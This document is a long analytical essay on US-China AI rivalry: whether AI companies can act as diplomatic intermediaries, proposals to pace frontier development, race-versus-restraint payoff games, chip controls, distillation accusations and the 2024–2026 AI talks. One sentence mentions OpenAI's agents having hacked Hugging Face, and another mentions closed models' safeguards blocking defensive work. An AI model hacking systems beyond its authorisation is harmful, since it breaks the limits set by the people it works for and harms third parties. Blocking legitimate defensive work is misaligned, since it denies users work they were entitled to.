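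Senators of both parties questioned Nvidia's loyalty. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman, asked whether "supposedly American companies" could be trusted with sensitive technology without perpetual oversight, and said that "allegiance to this country is not negotiable". Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Huang of spending years raising profits at the expense of national security. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records both statements. Huang agreed with them about the global AI race, telling the committee that America must win it, according to *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (The Straits Times, 2026).

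The personal allegations make this case unusual, but any executive with close contacts in both countries could face similar suspicion. An American's access to senior people in Beijing is useful for a go-between, but the same access would worry a Senate committee, whereas Algeria's diplomats did not have to prove their loyalty to the United States.

### Who can promise a slowdown?

Frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, could also offer to build them more slowly. If Chinese leaders fear that an American company is about to gain a decisive lead, a believable promise to slow down could reassure them more than any message.

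On 28 July 2026, employees of several labs published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that senior executives were among the signers. The signers said that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that a slowdown would need, but did not call for an immediate slowdown. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* explains that companies and countries would need a way to verify that everyone else was keeping to any agreement to slow down.

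In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (September 2026) proposed that companies first give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators regardless of what its competitors did.

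According to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), Amodei argued that under the plan, the companies could slow down only by as much time as they were ahead of Chinese projects. If they were eight months ahead, for example, they could delay by a total of eight months, and any further slowing would depend on China. So the labs are unwilling to promise to stay slow for years without a deal between governments, even though that promise would reassure Beijing most.

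They may also be unable to make it legally. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Musk, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly supported Amodei's proposals on 12 September, the day he published them. Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, claiming that this support amounted to an illegal agreement that made their subscriptions less valuable. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the subscribers also cited the July statement as evidence of earlier coordination.

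The plaintiffs object to competitors deciding together to produce less. They accept that any company may slow down by itself, and they do not object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, as AP's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) notes. American antitrust law gives little weight to the defence that a joint decision to produce less makes people safer. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978, when a society of engineers used it to justify a ban on competitive bidding. The plaintiffs must still prove that there was an agreement, and a few supportive public statements may not be enough.

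Amodei foresaw the problem and asked the government to mediate talks between the labs, or at least enable them. If American companies need their government's help to make a promise to each other, they almost certainly need it to make one to China.

A single company can still act alone. In November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, and would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. The essay also outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators and limits on how fast AI may improve itself.

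Anthropic gave something up by delaying, so the delay is better evidence of restraint than a speech. But forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. A Chinese official would also notice that Amodei wants to coordinate with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". Beijing could see this as an offer to slow down from someone who is also trying to hold China back.

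Amodei and Altman addressed the United Nations Security Council on 23 September 2026. According to Roytburg, Amodei suggested beginning with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then adding verification and a global alert system. Altman called for quick, shared reporting of incidents. The US government made China a similar proposal that week, but its officials had met their Chinese counterparts before the two executives spoke, so the speeches probably did not prompt it. The companies may have made the idea familiar in Washington beforehand.

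Supporters of pacing mostly want governments to do the negotiating. The Institute for Progress recommends that Washington use its AI talks with Beijing to write joint guidelines and prepare verification measures. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026) likewise called for the two governments to discuss pacing that September. Under such plans, companies would still explain what is technically possible and let inspectors in, but their role would be closer to that of the missile factories inspected under the INF Treaty than to Algeria's as a go-between.

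### Talk of a race

Sceptics think the labs have helped create the rivalry they now offer to calm. *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* (Werner, Palladium magazine, August 2024) argued that AI companies had stopped describing their work as progress for all humanity and begun presenting it as a contest with China. Werner suggests that this helps them avoid unwanted regulation, gain an advantage over domestic competitors and win public money. Altman, for instance, wrote a newspaper article that warned of Chinese leadership in AI and called for huge investment in infrastructure.

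People in China hear this talk too. If Chinese leaders believe that whoever is behind in AI will be permanently subject to whoever is ahead, they have reason to race harder, and Americans will then cite China's effort as proof that the race is real. Werner adds that leaders who lost hope of catching up might attack the chip supply or even invade Taiwan.

Werner infers the companies' motives from what they would gain. This does not prove that they are insincere, but later events fit the argument. In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House that the race would effectively be over if Chinese companies could train on copyrighted works and American ones could not. Nvidia and Anthropic have each used the race to argue for the policy that suits its business. Nvidia, which sells chips, has argued for selling them to China, while Anthropic, which competes with Chinese models, has argued for withholding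 them.

Money and contracts tie firms to their home governments in other ways. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was leading its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slower pace. Roytburg adds that only a few wealthy companies could easily meet the safety rules that Anthropic and OpenAI favour. Google researchers built the Habermas Machine, the AI mediator described earlier, while another part of Google sold cloud services to the Israeli government. Campion (2025) uses this in *The Multiverse of Artificial Intelligence* to show that one company can work on mediation and also profit from a party to a conflict. A Palestinian negotiator might reasonably hesitate to use Google's mediator even if the software were fair.

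Governments can also punish firms that refuse them. In early 2026 Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use its technology for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labelled the company a "supply chain risk", and OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to take its place, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Nearly a thousand OpenAI and Google employees signed a letter urging their employers to resist the same pressure.

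Anthropic can cite that dispute as evidence that it does not simply serve the American government. Amodei also replies to critics that the risks of AI depend on who builds it and how, and that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that a close race between the United States and China would push companies in both countries to release models without enough testing and make governments reluctant to regulate. Anthropic therefore wants the United States to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, and expects safety talks with China to go best with that lead in place.

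A comfortable lead would give American companies time for testing. But as Bauschard warns, it could also lead China to conclude that its time to act is running out. China could then be in the position of the declining state in the earlier two-period example, though it would be more likely to respond with sabotage and theft than with war.

Whether or not Anthropic is right about this, a company that publicly wants one side to win cannot expect the other side to treat it as neutral. The leading American labs also lack ordinary access to China. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models there, and since September 2025 Anthropic has refused to serve Chinese-controlled companies, wherever they are based. By Kydd's reasoning, Anthropic might be better at reassuring Washington about China. If it told officials there that a Chinese lab had become safer, they would have reason to listen, because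 it has no reputation for being soft on China.

### What Chinese firms could do

Chinese companies have even less independence. Bremmer describes a tightly controlled system in which companies serve the Communist Party's goals. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, criticized China's financial regulators in a speech. Within two weeks the authorities had stopped his payments company, Ant Group, from holding what would have been the largest share sale in history. A Chinese executive who took an unapproved peace proposal to Washington would be taking a serious risk.

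But Party control can make a Chinese executive a better messenger. If the head of Alibaba brought a proposal to Washington, American officials could assume that Beijing had allowed it, much as Knox's listeners knew he was reporting Khrushchev's own words. Beijing could infer much less about Washington's position from an American executive's proposal. In the same week that Amodei and Altman asked the Security Council for shared rules, Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Beijing could also make its companies obey an agreement without worrying about an antitrust suit, though outsiders would still need to verify that they were complying.

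Chinese firms have joined some shared commitments. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Zhipu AI of Beijing signed the same voluntary safety pledges as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and 17 Chinese companies signed similar pledges of their own that December. More of them could also publish the results of their safety evaluations. Anthropic reports that as of 2025 only three of China's 13 leading labs had published any.

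Many Chinese companies also release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. American researchers can test these themselves rather than rely on the company's claims. Clément Delangue, who heads Hugging Face, one of the companies that OpenAI's agents hacked, told the Security Council that when his team tried to use closed American models for defence, the models' safeguards blocked it. The team used an open Chinese model instead. However, users can remove an open model's safeguards, and Anthropic observes that Chinese labs increasingly keep their best models to themselves.

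Such contact is becoming harder on the American side as well. Maxwell reports that the Trump administration is considering making American companies disclose their use of Chinese models, and that two Republican lawmakers have opened an investigation into that use. An engineer at Alibaba who wanted to warn an American counterpart about a dangerous fault would probably need Beijing's permission, and the American might want legal advice before replying.

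## Will states use AI mainly to gain power over each other?

Governments restrict contact between their engineers and a rival's because they see AI as a source of national power. Sceptics therefore expect governments to use AI mostly for weapons, spying and economic growth, and think its use in diplomacy will matter much less.

The argument works even if no leader wants to dominate anyone. AI could bring better weapons, a richer economy to pay for them, and more insight from the same satellite images and intercepts. A leader who wants only safety must still consider what a rival would do with these advantages. As Schmidt warned, even a lead of a few months might grow, so a small gap is frightening. Leaders also can't count a rival's AI the way they count missiles. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) add that tests of AI systems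 are imprecise, so two governments may reach different conclusions about who is ahead.

A government in this position has reason to hurry and to keep its results secret, because pausing for safety tests might lose it the lead and publishing might help the rival catch up. Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie warned about this race. Companies already feel similar pressure. Miles Brundage, who used to advise OpenAI on policy, pointed out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had each reserved the right to relax their safeguards if competitors did. His paper appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

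### Two games

Whether reassurance can slow a race depends on what a state would gain by racing alone. Suppose two states each choose whether to race or to restrain their AI programmes, without knowing the other's choice. The table shows what one state gets from each combination of choices.

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State restrains** | 4 | 0 |
| **State races** | 3 or 5 | 2 |

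If racing alone is worth 3, this is a stag hunt, one of the games that the language models played. A state then races only because it fears that the other will. If the rival restrains itself with probability *p*, restraint is worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. Restraint is better when *p* is above two thirds. A state that puts the chance at 60% will race, but if a message or an inspection raises its estimate to 70%, it will hold back.

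If racing alone is worth 5, this is a prisoner's dilemma. Racing is then worth 3*p* + 2, which is always more than the 4*p* from restraint. Even a state certain that its rival will hold back gains an extra point by racing, so no reassurance will change its choice, but inspection still might. If the rival would detect a secret race in time and join it, the cheating state would get 2 instead of 5, and cheating would be worse than restraint once the chance of detection passed one third.

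Talk helps only if both states are in the stag hunt. If one state would get 3 from racing alone and the other would get 5, the second will race, and the first should race too if it knows this. A government therefore needs to know what its rival would gain from racing alone, as well as what it promises. But a rival that would gain 5 has an incentive to claim it would gain 3.

Researchers disagree about whether the AI race between superpowers is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats it as a prisoner's dilemma and measures a state's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. A state that pauses alone must lose by this measure, because the formula has no term for a disaster that racing might cause. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, include such dangers and conclude that a race to superintelligence is a stag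 hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. The algebra is sound in both papers, but they start from different assumptions.

Different parts of the rivalry probably fit different games. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt, which seems roughly right. Better attack drones are useful largely because the other side lacks them, so a state gains by building them whatever its rival does. Keeping AI from helping terrorists make a virus is different, because neither Washington nor Beijing gains much if the other's safeguards fail. In medicine or farming, neither government wants restraint, so there is nothing to negotiate. The hardest case is the training of the most powerful models, where the choice between 3 and 5 depends on how much a lead would be worth.

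### How decisive would a lead be?

James Fearon, whose bargaining theory explains why rational states fight, thinks a lead in AI would be worth less than many fear. He argues in his paper for the collection that even superintelligent AI would probably not free its owner from the threat of nuclear retaliation. To disarm a well-prepared rival, an attacker would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers and hidden weapons almost simultaneously, using thousands of parts that nobody could test together beforehand. Even a perfect missile shield would not be enough, since a desperate state could smuggle small bombs into the attacker's cities.

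His example is North Korea. Its economy is tiny compared with those of the United States, China or South Korea, yet its nuclear weapons make an invasion too dangerous for any of them. If that is right, a country that won the AI race could become enormously rich and still be unable to conquer China or the United States. The payoff from racing alone would then be closer to 3 than to 5.

Fearon makes an important exception for territory that one side values less than its own survival. Better targeting might help China disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. He guesses that AI would favour defenders overall, because attackers have to cross open ground, but a lead in AI could still matter around Taiwan, where China and the United States are most likely to fight.

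Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist who wrote another of the papers, observes that a state might attack a rival's data centres because it expects AI to be decisive, even if it is wrong. He therefore advises the country leading the AI race not to exaggerate how much AI will add to its military power. American officials have not followed this advice. President Trump said in July 2026 that whoever wins the race "is probably going to win, period", as quoted in GCSP's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026).

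### What the governments are doing

The United States is arming with AI quickly and openly. In an AI strategy issued in January 2026, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told the armed forces to treat moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that does not quite do what its makers intend. Few official documents match the sceptics' prediction so closely. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that Central Command was already using Anthropic's Claude in that year's war with Iran, through Maven, a military software platform made by Palantir.

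On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring together and improve the military's drone operations (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Two months later, an internal memo set near-term deadlines for organizing it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). In October Hegseth sought $50 billion for autonomous and robotic systems (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*), nearly four times the $13.4 billion the Pentagon requested for autonomy in fiscal year 2026.

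However, *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* (Lackey, 2026) describes two sweeping White House directives on AI, issued within two weeks of each other, that the military's budget did not match. A Chinese planner who judged American power by announcements alone would overestimate it.

China's official documents have set out similar aims for years. A 2017 plan set the goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In a 2019 defence white paper, the government wrote that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon", and in 2022 Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's congress that China would speed up development of unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities. A parade in Beijing in September 2025 included uncrewed aircraft, large underwater drones and four-legged robots. China publishes much less than the United States about what such programmes cost and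 whether they work, so American planners have to guess at both.

The evidence is mixed on whether China is racing to build superintelligence, which is a different goal from building military AI. Rendall and colleagues find little sign of such a race in the Chinese government's public statements and conduct. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people associated with the United States constructed almost all of the story of a race. A Chinese government plan from August 2025 supports their view, since it concentrates on spreading AI through industry and public services. But Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment, and American officials cannot see what the Chinese government does in secret.

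American policymakers' belief that they are in an AI race with China may matter more than whether there was one to begin with. In 2024 a commission set up by Congress recommended that the United States try to reach AGI first through a programme like the Manhattan Project. Republicans and Democrats both talk about AI as a race, and *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how the fear of losing to China has become an argument against regulating AI at home.

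### Chips

The United States also tries to hold China back. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that staying a couple of generations ahead in certain technologies was no longer enough and that the country needed "as large of a lead as possible". Three weeks later, the Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, citing their use in weapons and military decision-making. It tightened the rules in each of the next two years.

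President Trump then loosened the rules, most notably by allowing sales of Nvidia's H200. A January 2026 Commerce Department rule required officials to review these sales case by case and tied their volume to Nvidia's American sales. Rendall and colleagues see the loosening as a sign that Washington has not raced consistently. A government that thought the next few months would decide the course of the century would be unlikely to sell its rival such chips.

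American officials can sincerely regard the controls as a precaution while Chinese officials, equally sincerely, regard them as a plan to keep their country weak for good, especially after hearing Sullivan's phrase. Beijing has its own means of pressure. In October 2025 it announced sweeping controls on exports of rare earths, metals that chipmakers and arms manufacturers need, then suspended them for a year after Trump met Xi.

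A wider gap could make restraint easier for the front-runner and harder for the laggard. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two such rivals that each choose to race or pause. Both have the strongest reasons to race when they are nearly level. When the gap is larger, under some conditions the front-runner does best by pausing, while the laggard does best by racing to overtake it. Export controls that secured the lead Anthropic wants might therefore give China more reason to race.

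### Copying

On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency jointly accused Chinese companies of distilling American models "at an industrial scale". Distillation means training a model on the answers of a more capable one, which is much cheaper than developing the same capabilities independently. According to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026), the agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. They dated the activity to late 2024 and thought the Chinese government was probably aware of it. The companies allegedly bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among developers, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026).

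Anthropic had made a similar accusation in February 2026, when it disclosed that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude, as Just Security recounts. The White House had made a similar charge in April, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Beijing had made its own charge against US AI firms, reported in Deccan Chronicle's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026).

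China's foreign ministry called the September claims unfounded and credited the country's progress to self-reliance. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that a commerce ministry spokesperson called distillation a common practice that American companies also use, and promised countermeasures if Washington used it as a pretext for suppressing Chinese firms. The commerce ministry's position is easier to defend, since developers everywhere do distil models. But the dispute is mostly about whether Chinese companies used false accounts to do it against the owners' terms, which outsiders cannot settle without the American companies' records.

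If the accusation is true, it weakens the claim that China is about to win. Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders might be content to follow closely, let the Americans do the expensive exploring, and then put the results to better use. The day the advisory came out, Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said that companies that distil American models "can never get ahead of us". He may be too confident, because Chinese companies also do original research. But to the extent that they depend on American models, an American slowdown would slow them too, so the United States would lose less by restraining itself alone than the zero in the table implies.

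American companies will probably protect themselves from copying by showing users less of how their models work and keeping the best ones private. That would make copying harder, but it would also leave Chinese officials with less evidence of what the Americans have and more reason to assume the worst.

### Fewer people to obey

AI could also change who holds power within a country. Rulers have always needed many people to watch the population, fight and run the state, and some of those people refuse orders. In May 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead one of the Chinese army's best units against the protesters in Beijing, though other commanders obeyed. Two years later in Moscow, an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament during a coup, and the coup collapsed. East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 employees and even more informants in a country of 16 million, but could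 not save the government.

Software that reads every message, drones that follow orders and AI systems that do clerical work would make each of these refusals less important. Democracies face this danger too. Fearon cites research on coups in which a head of state, a general or the head of an AI company commands AI systems loyal to one person. Rendall and colleagues warn that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower dictators inside the United States. In a Brennan Center report, *The Business of Military AI*, Ayoub (2026) argues more modestly that the Pentagon's rapid spending on AI could endanger civil liberties without better oversight.

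Some evidence suggests that surveillance AI already helps rulers limit protest. Martin Beraja and three other economists found in *AI-tocracy* (2023) that Chinese local governments bought more facial-recognition AI after unrest, and that these purchases reduced later protests. The companies that won the contracts then developed more new products, so political control and technological progress helped each other.

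This matters for foreign restraint because it rewards racing whatever the rival does. Suppose racing always gives a ruler one extra point of security at home. In the stag hunt, racing alone is now worth 4 points and mutual racing 3. Restraint at best equals racing, and only if the rival is certain to restrain itself, so reassurance from abroad gives the ruler almost no reason to hold back.

War might also become less politically risky for rulers. Immanuel Kant argued in 1795 that citizens who would have to fight and pay for a war will hesitate to start one. A leader with robot soldiers and an automated economy would need their consent less. Such a leader would also find it harder to make believable promises, because a ruler nobody can remove has little to fear from the embarrassment of breaking them.

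The argument has limits. Camera surveillance and censorship need only fairly ordinary AI, so a ruler could accept a cap on the largest training runs and keep nearly all the benefit for domestic control. A ruler who is secure at home may also have less need for a foreign enemy, and can make concessions abroad without fearing domestic hawks. And rulers who care intensely about control have reason to dislike AI systems that might escape their control or that an ambitious subordinate might take over.

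### Would a faster race be safer?

In her paper for the collection, Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, argues that the riskiest time is the uncertain period before AGI arrives, when governments know that something important is coming but can't tell how close a rival is or what it intends. She compares this to the years from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She disputes the assumption that speed is the main danger, because a faster and more open race would shorten the uncertain period.

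Kreps imagines that governments and companies could then build separate AGI systems to simulate crises, with shared rules for testing them and presenting the results. Officials could see how the effects of a blockade or sanctions might spread into other areas. If rivals' systems predicted similar consequences from the same move, the rivals would be less likely to stumble into a war that neither wanted, even if they disagreed on their aims.

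Her argument depends on openness at least as much as on speed. She assumes that governments can observe rivals' test results, the scale of their training and similar signs of progress. But a race tends to remove the openness that would make it safe. She concedes that openness is itself a prisoner's dilemma, in which a state that reveals its progress may fall behind one that hides it.

A clearer view of the balance of power can also frighten the side that is behind. In 1961 American satellites showed that the Soviet Union had only a handful of long-range missiles, far fewer than Washington had feared, and an American official announced this. Many historians think exposing Soviet weakness was one reason Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba the next year. A fast AI race could have a similar effect by showing a government that it was losing while it still had time to act, like the declining state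 in the earlier two-period example.

Brundage thinks speed itself is dangerous. Hurried developers cut corners, and automated forces might escalate a clash before anyone could intervene, much as trading programs crashed the US stock market within minutes in 2010. The Cold War powers had years to develop deterrence and set up hotlines, while AI could change the balance of power in weeks or months. He predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people, whereas Kreps expected full AGI to take 15 to 30 years. Progress since September 2025 has been much closer to Brundage's forecast, so the long period of ambiguity that worried Kreps may not happen, and governments will have less time to build the shared institutions she wanted.

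Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe look for a way to make the AI race more visible without stopping it. They place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, because the same system can serve a delivery company or an army, and inspectors could tell which only by seeing secrets that no state would reveal. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel that makes military AI recognizable, for example with digital watermarks or separate hardware. Military and civilian rockets had become easy to tell apart in a similar way by the 1970s, when the superpowers kept missiles in hardened underground silos and launched satellites from open pads.

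But armies wanted silos because they protected the missiles, and a watermark that identifies military drones to the enemy has no such advantage for its owner. Vaynman and Volpe also admit that their cartel would work only if getting to AGI first brought no massive advantage. The proposal might help with weapons whose value doesn't depend on surprise, but it would help least with the capabilities that states fear most.

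### A danger to both

The best reply to the sceptics is that losing control of AI would hurt everyone. Thomas Greminger, director of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, argues in the GCSP article that this danger gives rivals a common interest, as nuclear weapons and the thinning ozone layer did. He notes that in July 2026 Xi called for measures to prevent AI risks, while Trump spoke of winning the race.

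A shared danger can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. In the version where racing alone yields 5 points, suppose that any race, by one state or both, has a 15% chance of causing a disaster that takes 20 points from each state. This lowers every average payoff by 3 points except that of mutual restraint, which stays at 4. Racing alone now yields 2, mutual racing −1 and restraint alone −3. A state should therefore restrain itself if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to do the same. If the disaster took less than about 7 points from each state, however, racing would still be better whatever the rival did.

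Roussel and colleagues get a similar result from their fuller model, which also assumes a 15% risk. They base the figure on surveys of AI researchers, who disagree widely. They also find that a pause is easier to sustain when winning brings less advantage, so Fearon's argument about nuclear weapons and the argument from shared danger support each other.

Whether leaders believe in the danger matters most. Roussel and colleagues cite rising public concern, including a poll in which 64% of Americans wanted no superintelligence until developers could show that it was safe and controllable. But voters do not decide how fast the Pentagon or the Chinese army moves. If only one government takes the danger seriously, it may restrain itself while the other races, or decide that it must race too because a reckless rival would be worse. Better communication could help by letting each side's scientists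 show the other side's leaders what has gone wrong in the scientists' own laboratories.

Fearon sees a more limited common interest in keeping AI from helping small groups make biological or chemical weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated against the spread of nuclear weapons while building their own, because each lost something when another country got the bomb. The United States and China could do the same with dangerous biology and still compete over drones and chips. He warns that this would be harder, because research that could produce a weapon often produces medicines too, and monitors would struggle to tell weapons work from medical work.

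## What have the US-China talks on AI achieved?

In official talks on AI, the United States and China have tried to cooperate against a few shared dangers while competing over almost everything else. By early December 2026, they had agreed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and had promised to set up a regular dialogue and a channel for communicating about incidents. They had announced no limits on AI and no inspections, and had not said publicly what would count as an incident.

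### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to start talks on AI when they met near San Francisco in November 2023. Their officials met behind closed doors in Geneva on 14 May 2024. *In first AI dialogue, US cites 'misuse' of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024) reports that the Americans raised "the misuse of AI" by China and others, while the Chinese rebuked Washington for its "restrictions and pressure".

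The two delegations came to Geneva with different aims. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks in detail, while the Chinese brought foreign-policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* gives a more favorable account, describing the meeting as "setting up the table" for later work. That is a fair standard for a first meeting, but the next round came 28 months later.

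Better preparation could have matched the delegations so that engineers met engineers, but China would still have wanted access to the best chips, which the United States refused to trade. Chinese officials had little reason to help with American worries about AI while American rules kept those chips out of their country.

On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the commitment, which China had not made before. It required little of either government, since no leader wants a machine to start a nuclear war without permission. It also covers only the final decision, so AI could still interpret the radar data, rank the options and warn a president that six minutes remained to choose. A president who simply approved the machine's recommendation would arguably have kept the promise.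 Neither government has explained how the other could check that it was keeping the commitment.

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, later called the progress made under Biden "a breaking of the seal". He urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue but found them uninterested, according to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026).

### How the talks restarted

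The Trump administration changed its mind in spring 2026, after Anthropic introduced a powerful model called Mythos. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* reports that Mythos alarmed Washington and Beijing, and that officials quietly discussed an emergency channel before Trump visited China in May. Anthropic therefore probably did more for diplomacy by alarming both governments than it could have as an intermediary.

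Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. The White House's summary, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), published two days later, announced a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". On 19 May a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said the presidents had also agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Gov.cn, the Chinese government's website. Scholars at Fudan CGAIG (2026), an AI governance centre in Shanghai, thought the visit had helped bring AI into a more pragmatic framework for talks.

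The officials took four months to meet. In July, Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that they would meet before Xi visited Washington. They met on the weekend before the visit, during the eighth round of trade talks. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the meeting the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations.

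Holding the AI talks alongside the trade talks had an advantage over the Geneva talks because Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, led for the Americans and could speak for Trump on both tariffs and AI. But a dispute over soybeans or rare earths could now disrupt the AI talks too, and the trade truce expires in January 2027.

### The two texts of September

Before Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, neither he nor Trump had welcomed talk of slowing AI down. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that Trump had called fears of an AI catastrophe a "sick conspiracy" to help China catch up, and that Chinese leaders and media had criticized Amodei's warnings as "fearmongering" meant to help the United States.

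The two governments still agreed on two steps, which they described in separate texts. The White House published its version in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Chinese State Council published nearly the same sentences the next day, as did China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026).

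| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Purpose of the channel | SI incidents | AI incidents |
| Definition of an incident | None | None |

Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reports that the White House announced that both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. Chinese officials used "AI" throughout their version. The difference may be harmless, like the deliberate ambiguities in the Good Friday Agreement, because it lets each leader use his preferred term at home. It would matter if the people running the incident channel took the words literally. Superintelligence in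 its older sense means a system more intelligent than any human, so an "SI incident" could exclude a fault in an ordinary chatbot or drone.

The US and Chinese governments promised to discuss AI risks but did not commit to reducing any specific one. Neither mentioned chips, training limits or inspections in its announcement of the dialogue. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wrote that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

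ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) judged that the summit produced no major breakthroughs. It quoted Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who saw the working-level contacts as an effort to make stability depend less on the two leaders' personal relations. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible".

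Some commentators have linked the incident channel to the Chinese ship that American forces nearly boarded, because CNN revealed the episode a week before the summit, but no official has confirmed the link. Officials were already discussing an emergency channel in May, so CNN's report cannot have given them the idea. It is only a guess that American officials may have known about the near-boarding before the public did.

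### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

On 10 November Bessent said he wanted the dialogue to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. China had not publicly listed those subjects.

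Six days later, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced AI chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Bessent later said that American labs needed to keep their technological lead, but that competition would not affect what the two countries had agreed about military AI. A Chinese official could reasonably find competition and cooperation hard to separate, as the Chinese delegation had in Geneva. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the leaders left their disputes over chips and export controls unresolved.

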